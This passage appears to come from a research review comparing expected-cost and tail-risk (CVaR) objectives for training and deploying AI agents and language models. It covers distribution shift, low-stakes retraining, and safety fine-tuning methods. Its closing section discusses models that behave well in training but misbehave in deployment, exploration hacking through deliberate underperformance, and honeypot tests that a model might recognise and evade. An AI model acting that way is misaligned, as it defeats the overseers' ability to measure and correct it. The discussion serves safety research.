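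*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), a version of the same project, enlarged the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than the choice or size of the uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues had suggested that robust methods do no better because they distort the training distribution without any information about the target. When Liu and colleagues used target data to choose the settings, the robust methods improved notably.

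The poor results may be partly due to the use of accuracy as the metric, because tail objectives have little room to change how models rank by accuracy. The finding about the kind of shift does not depend on the metric.

Evidence from social science suggests that observable shifts can help determine how large a shift to guard against. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) used 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the data at the other and checked how often the prediction interval contained the actual result. Intervals that assumed no shift or only covariate shift contained it too rarely. Worst-case intervals contained it often enough when Jin and colleagues set the size of the worst case from the data, but were too wide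 to be efficient.

They then measured both kinds of shift on a standardised scale and found that the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. Covariate shift explained little of the change in results, but its size predicted how large the conditional shift could be. Intervals built on that relation kept their coverage and were much shorter. If a similar relation held for AI agents, an engineer could use early deployment inputs to set the size of a hedge before she knew how the tasks turned out.

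Jin and colleagues limit the pattern to settings where many small, accidental differences separate the sites. They say it may fail, for example, when participants change from university students to middle-aged people. A commercial release to a new kind of customer resembles that case, so the pattern may not hold there. The pattern doesn't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who measured how much each kind of shift reduced accuracy, whereas Jin and colleagues compared the sizes of the shifts.

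Results on tabular data may also be a poor guide to language models. Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift to be rarer in vision and language, because a picture or a text usually contains most of what determines the right answer. Agents fall somewhere in between, because a request can leave out facts that matter. The same request to "clear out the old records" is harmless in a company with backups and destructive in one without them. If the log doesn't record whether backups exist, a change of customer will look like a conditional shift.

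### Estimating the deployment mix

An expected-utility trainer would rather find out what deployment will be like than guard against every possibility. In the migration example, she needs only a rough estimate of how common migrations will be. B has a lower expected cost than A when migrations exceed about 0.14% of tasks, and a lower expected cost than the agent that refuses everything when they stay below about 8.6%, so any estimate between those limits leads her to choose B.

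She can often make that estimate before anyone has judged the outcomes. Suppose a program flags requests that look like migrations. In tests it flags 90% of real migrations and 1% of other tasks, and in a trial release it flags 3% of requests. If s is the true share, then 0.03 = 0.90s + 0.01(1 − s), so

s = (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 2.2%.

At that share, A's error cost is about 2.27 per task and B's is about 0.37. The calculation assumes that migrations and other tasks each look the same in deployment as they did in testing. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a study of how to estimate the share of each class in unlabelled data, notes that the problem can't be learned unless something stays the same between the two settings. If the program had begun to flag 2.9% of ordinary requests, the true share would be only 0.11%, and A would be the better choice.

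With an estimate of the deployment mix, she can weight each logged task x by w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p is its probability in the log and q its probability in deployment. Migrations get a weight of about 22 and other tasks about 0.98, and the weighted average cost is the expected cost under the new mix. When tasks have no named types, engineers can train a classifier to tell logged inputs from deployment inputs. If it was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an input a 90% chance of coming from deployment, that input's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Even if the effect of such weights fades while a large network trains, they still work for *choosing* between finished models.

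Like CVaR, reweighting can't raise a probability of zero, but unlike CVaR, it doesn't change the outcomes for a given input. Very large weights make the result depend on a few examples, and Jin and colleagues note that such weights are often unstable in practice. B's cost on migrations is estimated from only 10 destructive actions, so its relative error is roughly 30%.

Gathering more cases deals with the zeros and small counts directly. The engineer could run both models on 10,000 migrations in a test copy of the system, where she would expect about 1,000 destructive actions from A and 100 from B. She would use these tests to measure the rates but not to estimate the mix, since they would make migrations look common. Liu and colleagues tried targeted collection for the move from California to Puerto Rico. They identified the people for whom the relation between features and income differed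 most between the two places, mainly college-educated workers in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 examples from that group improved accuracy more than adding 250 examples from randomly chosen Puerto Ricans.

They also guessed that language was involved and added a feature for English proficiency, which cut the accuracy drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature gave no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota. The fix came from understanding one particular shift, so someone must repeat that work for each new target. That work also needs some data from the target. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 shifts between places, notes that the source data may provide little insight into the target under conditional shift.

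Better estimates can also improve a robust method. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) proposes checking a model's past predictions and using the results to move the uncertainty set closer to the true distribution. It reports better decisions on synthetic problems and a real problem of preparing for power outages.

How much hedging and estimation still disagree depends on how far the evidence narrows the range of possible task shares. Suppose the engineer knows before release only that migrations will make up between 0.1% and 20% of tasks. The maxmin rule then selects the agent that refuses everything, because its cost is 1 and B's worst-case cost is 2.12. If she instead treats each order of magnitude within the range as equally likely, the mean share is about 3.8% and B's expected cost is 0.52, so she deploys B. After a trial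 release narrows the range to between 0.5% and 4%, B's worst-case cost is 0.54 and A's is 4.02, so both rules select B.

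## Correctable and uncorrectable errors in AI safety training

An organisation can use a trial release to choose between models only if it can tolerate the errors the agent makes during the trial. If it can, the engineers count the errors and retrain. If one error can do permanent damage, they need to know the error rates before any release. AI safety researchers treat correctable and uncorrectable errors as separate problems, and the case for a tail objective differs between them.

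### The low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the correctable case in 2021 and called it low-stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines a low-stakes environment as one where a few decisions can cause only a little damage. The developers also keep training the model on the decisions it faces in use, so changes in conditions soon enter the training data.

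The formal version has three quantities.

- ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to total utility, assuming that the model behaves well afterwards. An action that disabled the retraining would count with all its later consequences, so ρ would be very large.
- k is the delay before retraining, measured in decisions. The model makes k more decisions before the lesson from one of them can affect its behaviour.
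- T is the total number of decisions.

With a perfect training objective, the developers can aim for a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system (one that does what they intend) would achieve, where O(…) omits a constant factor.

The square root comes from a standard result about learning in small steps. Suppose the loss is convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl. Over T decisions, a learner that takes steps of size s then loses at most

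D²/(2s) + sG²T/2

more than it would have lost with the best fixed setting. D is the distance from the starting point to that setting, and G is the steepest slope of the loss, which grows with ρ. Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to arrive. Large steps make the second term large, because it overreacts to each new case. The best compromise is s = D/(G√T), which gives a total of DG√T.

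Suppose an agent works only on files with good backups, so its worst action is as bad as 5 wasted tasks, and each lesson takes 20 tasks to reach the model. Then ρk is 100. The table sets the hidden constant to 1 and compares this agent with one whose worst action is as bad as 1,000 wasted tasks.

| Tasks | Shortfall if ρ = 5 | Per task | Shortfall if ρ = 1,000 | Per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 2 million | 200 |
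| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 20 million | 20 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 200 million | 2 |

The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of tasks, so the shortfall per task shrinks towards zero. With ρ = 5, it takes a million tasks to reduce the shortfall to 0.1 per task. With ρ = 1,000, it takes 40 billion, because the number of tasks needed grows with the square of ρ.

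Average performance is enough in this setting. ρ already limits the size of any loss, so the organisation doesn't need a tail objective to protect it against a very large one. It doesn't need one for deployment shift either, because retraining limits how long a shift can do harm. Suppose migrations jump from 0.1% to 20% of Model A's tasks, and a destructive action counts as a loss of 5. A's loss rises by about 0.1 per task. If retraining takes 1,000 tasks to catch up, the total loss from the shift is about 96 wasted tasks, however long the deployment goes on.

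Even under the low-stakes assumption, the proof of the guarantee requires a convex loss. Neural networks don't have one, so for them the bound is a reasonable expectation but unproven. The assumption removes the problem of distribution shift, but the error costs must still be specified correctly. Retraining a model on wrong costs makes it better at the wrong thing, and many small decisions can add up to serious harm if nobody understands them well enough to score them.

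### When retraining comes too late

Now suppose that some of the data has no backup, and losing it would close the organisation. The jump in migrations is the same as before. Model A acts destructively on 10% of migrations, so it now does so on 2% of its tasks. This gives it a 33% chance of destroying something within the first 20 tasks, before any retraining. Model B errs on 1% of migrations, so its chance is about 4%. Retraining would correct both models, but it can't restore the data.

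The bound still holds mathematically, but it is useless. If the loss is as bad as a million wasted tasks and k is 20, the permitted shortfall over a million tasks is equivalent to 20 billion wasted tasks, or 20,000 per task. An agent that refused every task would fall short by only 1 per task.

Irreversibility alone doesn't show that expected cost is the wrong objective. An engineer can assign an irreversible loss a cost of a million, and expected cost then rules out both models, since even in the original log A costs about 100 per task and B about 10. But irreversibility takes away her easiest way of finding out the probabilities. To beat the agent that refuses everything, a model must act destructively less than once in a million tasks. Confirming that at the 95% level takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests must resemble deployment. If she can't run them, she has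 to act on a probability she can't check, which is the situation Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of ambiguity aversion describes.

She can also change the setting instead of the objective. If deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days, most deletions become correctable. If a person must approve any action on data without a backup, ρ is much smaller for the decisions the agent makes alone. These measures add some overhead to every task, but they don't require an estimate of how often the agent would go wrong.

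### A safety case built on low stakes

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues apply this approach to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given context. They consider the danger of sabotage, such as the agent reporting false results.

The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and training rewards them accordingly. Buhl and colleagues then need to establish four things:

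1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters at that point make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training in deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at that error rate.

A limit on the error rate doesn't determine which decisions go wrong, so in the worst case the errors are the most harmful ones. If no decision can do more harm than ρ wasted tasks, an error rate of at most ε limits the average harm to ερ. With ε = 1%, that limit is 0.05 wasted tasks per task when ρ is 5, and 10,000 when ρ is a million.

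The deployment plan is therefore designed mostly to keep ρ small. One copy of the system can only answer developers' questions and can't run code. Another copy runs experiments for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection. Buhl and colleagues expect each run to replace one or two weeks of human work. The copy sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The resets limit how many actions the agent can coordinate.

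Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument on this basis. Their sketch also assumes that the system isn't extremely superhuman. A persuasive research paper with a hidden flaw could do a lot of damage after it leaves the data centre, so the claim that stakes are low has to cover what people do with the results.

### Limits on average harm

Most safety training of language models happens before release and concerns harmful text. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training raises the predicted reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers rank the responses on each, and a cost model learns to give harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

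Their original goal is to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of *every* response at or below zero. They write that guaranteeing this for all possible responses isn't straightforward with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The computer solves this by minimising −E[reward] + λ(E[cost] + d) over models while it adjusts λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit. For any fixed λ, this is average-loss training in which a unit of harm costs λ units of helpfulness. Instead of stating that price, the engineers state a limit, and training finds the price.

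Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful afterwards. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a related data set of human judgments, shows that the distribution of the same model's cost scores on prompts written to provoke harmful answers moved lower after Safe RLHF.

A limit on the average harm score lets very safe responses offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this safety compensation. Suppose the limit is zero. A model that gives harmful responses scoring +5 on 30% of prompts and harmless responses scoring −10 on the rest averages −5.5, so it passes. A model that gives harmful responses scoring +5 on only 5% of prompts, but whose harmless responses score −0.2, averages +0.06, so it fails.

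Researchers use this result to argue for tail objectives, but the fault is in the costs. The cost model learns from comparisons, on the assumption that people judge response 1 more harmful than response 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(c₁ − c₂))),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two scores. A gap of 5 means that people would agree on the ranking 99.3% of the time. It doesn't measure how much worse one response is than the other. Two responses can be 10 points apart because people rank them reliably, although neither does any harm. These scores are not error costs in the sense that expected-utility theory requires.

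If every harmless response counts as zero, the averages become 1.5 and 0.25, and the second model correctly ranks as better. CVaR at α = 0.05 wouldn't have helped, because the worst 5% of responses score +5 for both models.

Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit on average harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. This protects against sampling error in the average, but it would still let safe responses compensate for harmful ones.

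### Training on the worst responses

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024), Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues replace the average reward with CVaR. Because they apply it to reward rather than cost, the tail is the lowest-reward share of responses. They use CVaR because a minority of users send toxic prompts, which can lead to rare but serious harmful outputs, and because limits on average harm allow the compensation described above.

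Their algorithm generates a batch of responses, scores each one, and eventually updates the model using only the lowest-scoring responses. Because a model trained only on failures may never learn what success looks like, training starts with the full batch, from a model that already imitates good examples, and gradually drops the better responses until only the lowest-scoring share α remains.

In the tests, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments in a non-toxic one. The table gives the average score on the hardest prompts, and higher scores are better.

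| Task | Imitating good examples | Ordinary RLHF | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

On the two toxicity tasks, the gain over ordinary RLHF is several times the variation between training runs. The gain on film reviews is less certain, since the standard deviations over three runs were 0.37 and 0.51. The text also became slightly less fluent. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

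Chaudhary and colleagues also report that the CVaR model did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts, in which case an expected-cost minimiser would choose it too. The result is evidence that training that concentrates on difficult cases can be effective, but it gives no reason to accept a worse average for a better tail.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) aim to make the trained model less costly than a reference model across the whole distribution. If a model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, Q(q) is the cost at quantile q. One model has first-order stochastic dominance in safety over another if its Q is no higher at any quantile. Anyone who prefers lower costs should accept such an improvement, whatever their attitude to risk, because the average and every CVaR fall or stay the same.

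Most pairs of models aren't ordered this way, including the two agents of the running example. B's cost is 999 lower between quantiles 0.9999 and 0.99999, which contributes 0.00009 × 999 ≈ 0.090 to the average. A's cost is 1 lower between quantiles 0.84999 and 0.9799, which contributes about 0.130, so A's expected cost is about 0.04 lower. If we weight only the worst 1% of quantiles, each by 100, the first figure becomes 8.99 and the second becomes 0, so B's CVaR is about 8.99 lower.

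Chittepu and colleagues turn this into a training method, which they call Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD. It maximises reward, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, subject to

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq ≥ κ.

The weights w(q) express the attitude to risk. Equal weights correspond to the average, and weights only on the highest quantiles correspond to CVaR.

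The constraint counts the places where the new model is better but not those where it is worse. With Model A as the reference, equal weights and κ = 0.08, Model B would pass despite its higher expected cost. Chittepu and colleagues state that the promised improvement depends on the losses vanishing, and that the losses typically approach zero near the end of training. Engineers who use the method should therefore measure the losses as well.

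Chittepu and colleagues justify the method by citing rare catastrophic events, uncertainty about the distribution, and uses such as medicine that demand near-zero tolerance for harm. The first concerns error costs, the second is a reason to hedge, and the third reflects either a high cost or an attitude to risk.

In tests of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, using BeaverTails data, the cost model classified 55% of responses as safe after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with CVaR weights but 92% with equal weights, and the equal-weight result varied by about 5 points between runs.

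The CVaR version had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, by about 12.5 on the cost model's scale. Since the tail improved, the higher average must come from the lower quantiles, where nearly all the responses were already harmless and Safe RLHF had pushed their scores further down. The average therefore partly measures differences among harmless responses, which weakens the usual expected-utility objection to accepting a higher average cost for a better tail. The better tail did come at the expense of helpfulness, on which the CVaR model lost more often to Safe RLHF.

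### Which outcomes the tail covers

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. A tail can therefore cover the worst responses to each prompt, the worst prompts, or the worst combinations of prompt and response.

In Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, the objective uses the first of these. For each prompt x, it takes the CVaR of the reward over the model's own possible responses, and it then averages over prompts:

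maximise E_x [ CVaR_α (reward of the response to x) ].

In the dual form, the adversary can make bad responses to a given prompt up to 1/α times as common, but it can't change how often users send that prompt.

Suppose 10% of prompts are hostile. Model F gives a harmful response to every hostile prompt and to no others. Model G gives a harmful response to each prompt with probability 10%, whether or not it is hostile. Each harmful response has a cost of 10. With α = 0.1, the measures are as follows.

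| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR over responses to each prompt, then the average over prompts | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR over all prompts and responses together | 10 | 10 |
| Average over responses to each prompt, then CVaR over prompts | 10 | 1 |

If hostile prompts rise to half of all prompts, F's expected cost rises to 5 and G's stays at 1. The per-prompt objective ranks F first, although the shift raises F's cost. The pooled tail scores them equally. Only the last measure, which Duchi and colleagues use to guard against a change in the mix of inputs, ranks G first.

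Optimizing the per-prompt tail protects against unlucky sampling, which may matter to a person who asks a medical question once and gets one answer. It does little to protect against deployment shift, because after release the chance of each response to a fixed prompt depends on the model and its sampling settings, which the developer controls.

The earlier CVaR method, by Chaudhary and colleagues, selects the lowest rewards across a whole batch of different prompts, so its tail is pooled, like RAD's. Liu, Wu and colleagues describe it as if it worked prompt by prompt, like their own method. Pooling gives the model more practice on difficult prompts, but it also selects unlucky responses to easy ones. None of the three methods takes the tail over whole deployments, where correlated failures would appear.

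### Letting the user choose α

Liu and colleagues mainly aim to build a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. They trained on α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested on the values in between, mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead of sorting responses, and train a second network to predict the threshold for each prompt and α.

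The table shows results on a task that rewards harmless answers. Each column gives the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses, and higher is better.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained for the task | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained separately at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with α as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 |

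The adjustable model nearly matches models trained separately for each α. Caution also seems to have barely reduced performance on this task in the table, since the model trained at α = 0.1 did better than the one trained at 0.9 even when the test covered the worst 80% of responses. On film reviews the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.79 and 0.89 at α = 0.8, but the variation between runs exceeded that difference.

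Liu and colleagues say that the right α depends on the application and on users' preferences about safety and usefulness. This is the risk-aversion reading, in which α is a matter of taste. They acknowledge that they don't solve the problem of choosing α, and that no field using CVaR seems to have an agreed procedure. People usually set it by regulation or by trying several values.

A control of this kind is not a suitable hedge. A user can know her own attitude to risk, but she has no evidence about how much more common harmful responses will become after release. A person who wants harmful answers could also choose a large α. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that high-stakes applications restrict users to a tested range of α and record their choices. A harmful answer often hurts somebody other than the user, which is another reason for the developer to set α.

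### Tests on different prompts

The hedging argument predicts that tail training should help most when deployment differs from training. Few of these experiments test that.

| Method | What the tail covers | Test most relevant to shift |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | No tail, only an average limit | New adversarial prompts between training rounds |
| CVaR fine-tuning (Chaudhary and colleagues) | Prompts and responses together | Average score on the most difficult prompts |
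| RAD (Chittepu and colleagues) | Prompts and responses together | A separate benchmark of adversarial prompts |
| Risk-conditioned fine-tuning (Liu and colleagues) | Responses to each prompt | Values of α not used in training |

Dai and colleagues wrote new adversarial prompts after each round and then trained on them. That brings the training data closer to deployment, as retraining would in a low-stakes setting, but it doesn't test how the model handles prompts it wasn't trained on. Chaudhary and colleagues' scores on difficult prompts show what would happen if users sent only prompts like the worst ones in the same data sets, so they test one extreme change in the mix of prompts. The main experiments on risk-conditioned fine-tuning vary α but not the source of the prompts.

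RAD has the most direct test. Chittepu and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts that they had not used to train or select any model. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each RAD version's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's.

| RAD weights | RAD less harmful | Tie | Safe RLHF less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (rising smoothly towards the tail) | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
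| Exponential (rising smoothly towards the tail) | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Wang (another tail weighting) | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that putting more weight on the tail makes a model more robust to shift. The results for power and exponential weights, which lead by 8 to 10 points, support this to some extent. CVaR leads by less than 4 points, and its own winning percentage varied by almost 8 points across three runs. The smooth power and exponential weights still count every quantile, as does the blend of average and CVaR.

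A win on this test means only that one response was less harmful than another. It doesn't show how often either model does something seriously harmful, so it can't provide the 1/α needed for a hedge. The benchmark's one advantage is that its scores don't come from a cost or reward model that also guided the training, as most of the other safety scores do.

### Models that behave differently in deployment

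Some researchers worry that an AI system could develop its own goals and behave well only during training. Bad actions would then become common when nobody can correct them. This supports the hedging reading of tail objectives, because bad actions would be rarer in training than afterward.

But giving more weight to the worst training examples may miss the problem entirely. If the system never misbehaves in training, its log is as clean as Model C's, and CVaR has no misbehaviour to emphasise. Suppose instead that it misbehaves on one in a million training tasks and on 1% of tasks in deployment. The probability has grown by a factor of 10,000, so α would have to be 0.0001, and the tail of a million-task log would be 100 tasks, including the one where the system misbehaved. The smallest α that Liu and colleagues use in training is 0.1, which allows for a tenfold increase.

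This kind of shift also differs from a change of customers because the system's own behaviour produces it. Buhl and colleagues discuss a related problem they call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training can't reinforce them. Their limit on the error rate holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform. They want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they say nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

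In a low-stakes setting, engineers could retrain a model on its first bad actions in deployment. If one such action is enough to cause a catastrophe, they have to provoke the behaviour beforehand. Buhl and colleagues suggest supplementing their argument with evidence from the model's internal workings and with tests such as honeypots, staged situations in which a model appears to have an opportunity to misbehave. An engineer might build a realistic copy of the payroll system that seems unmonitored. If the agent deletes it, she has an example to which she can assign a cost, and average-loss training can use that example as well as a tail objective can. If the agent recognises the test and leaves the data alone, she has no example for either objective and must rely on limiting what the agent can do.
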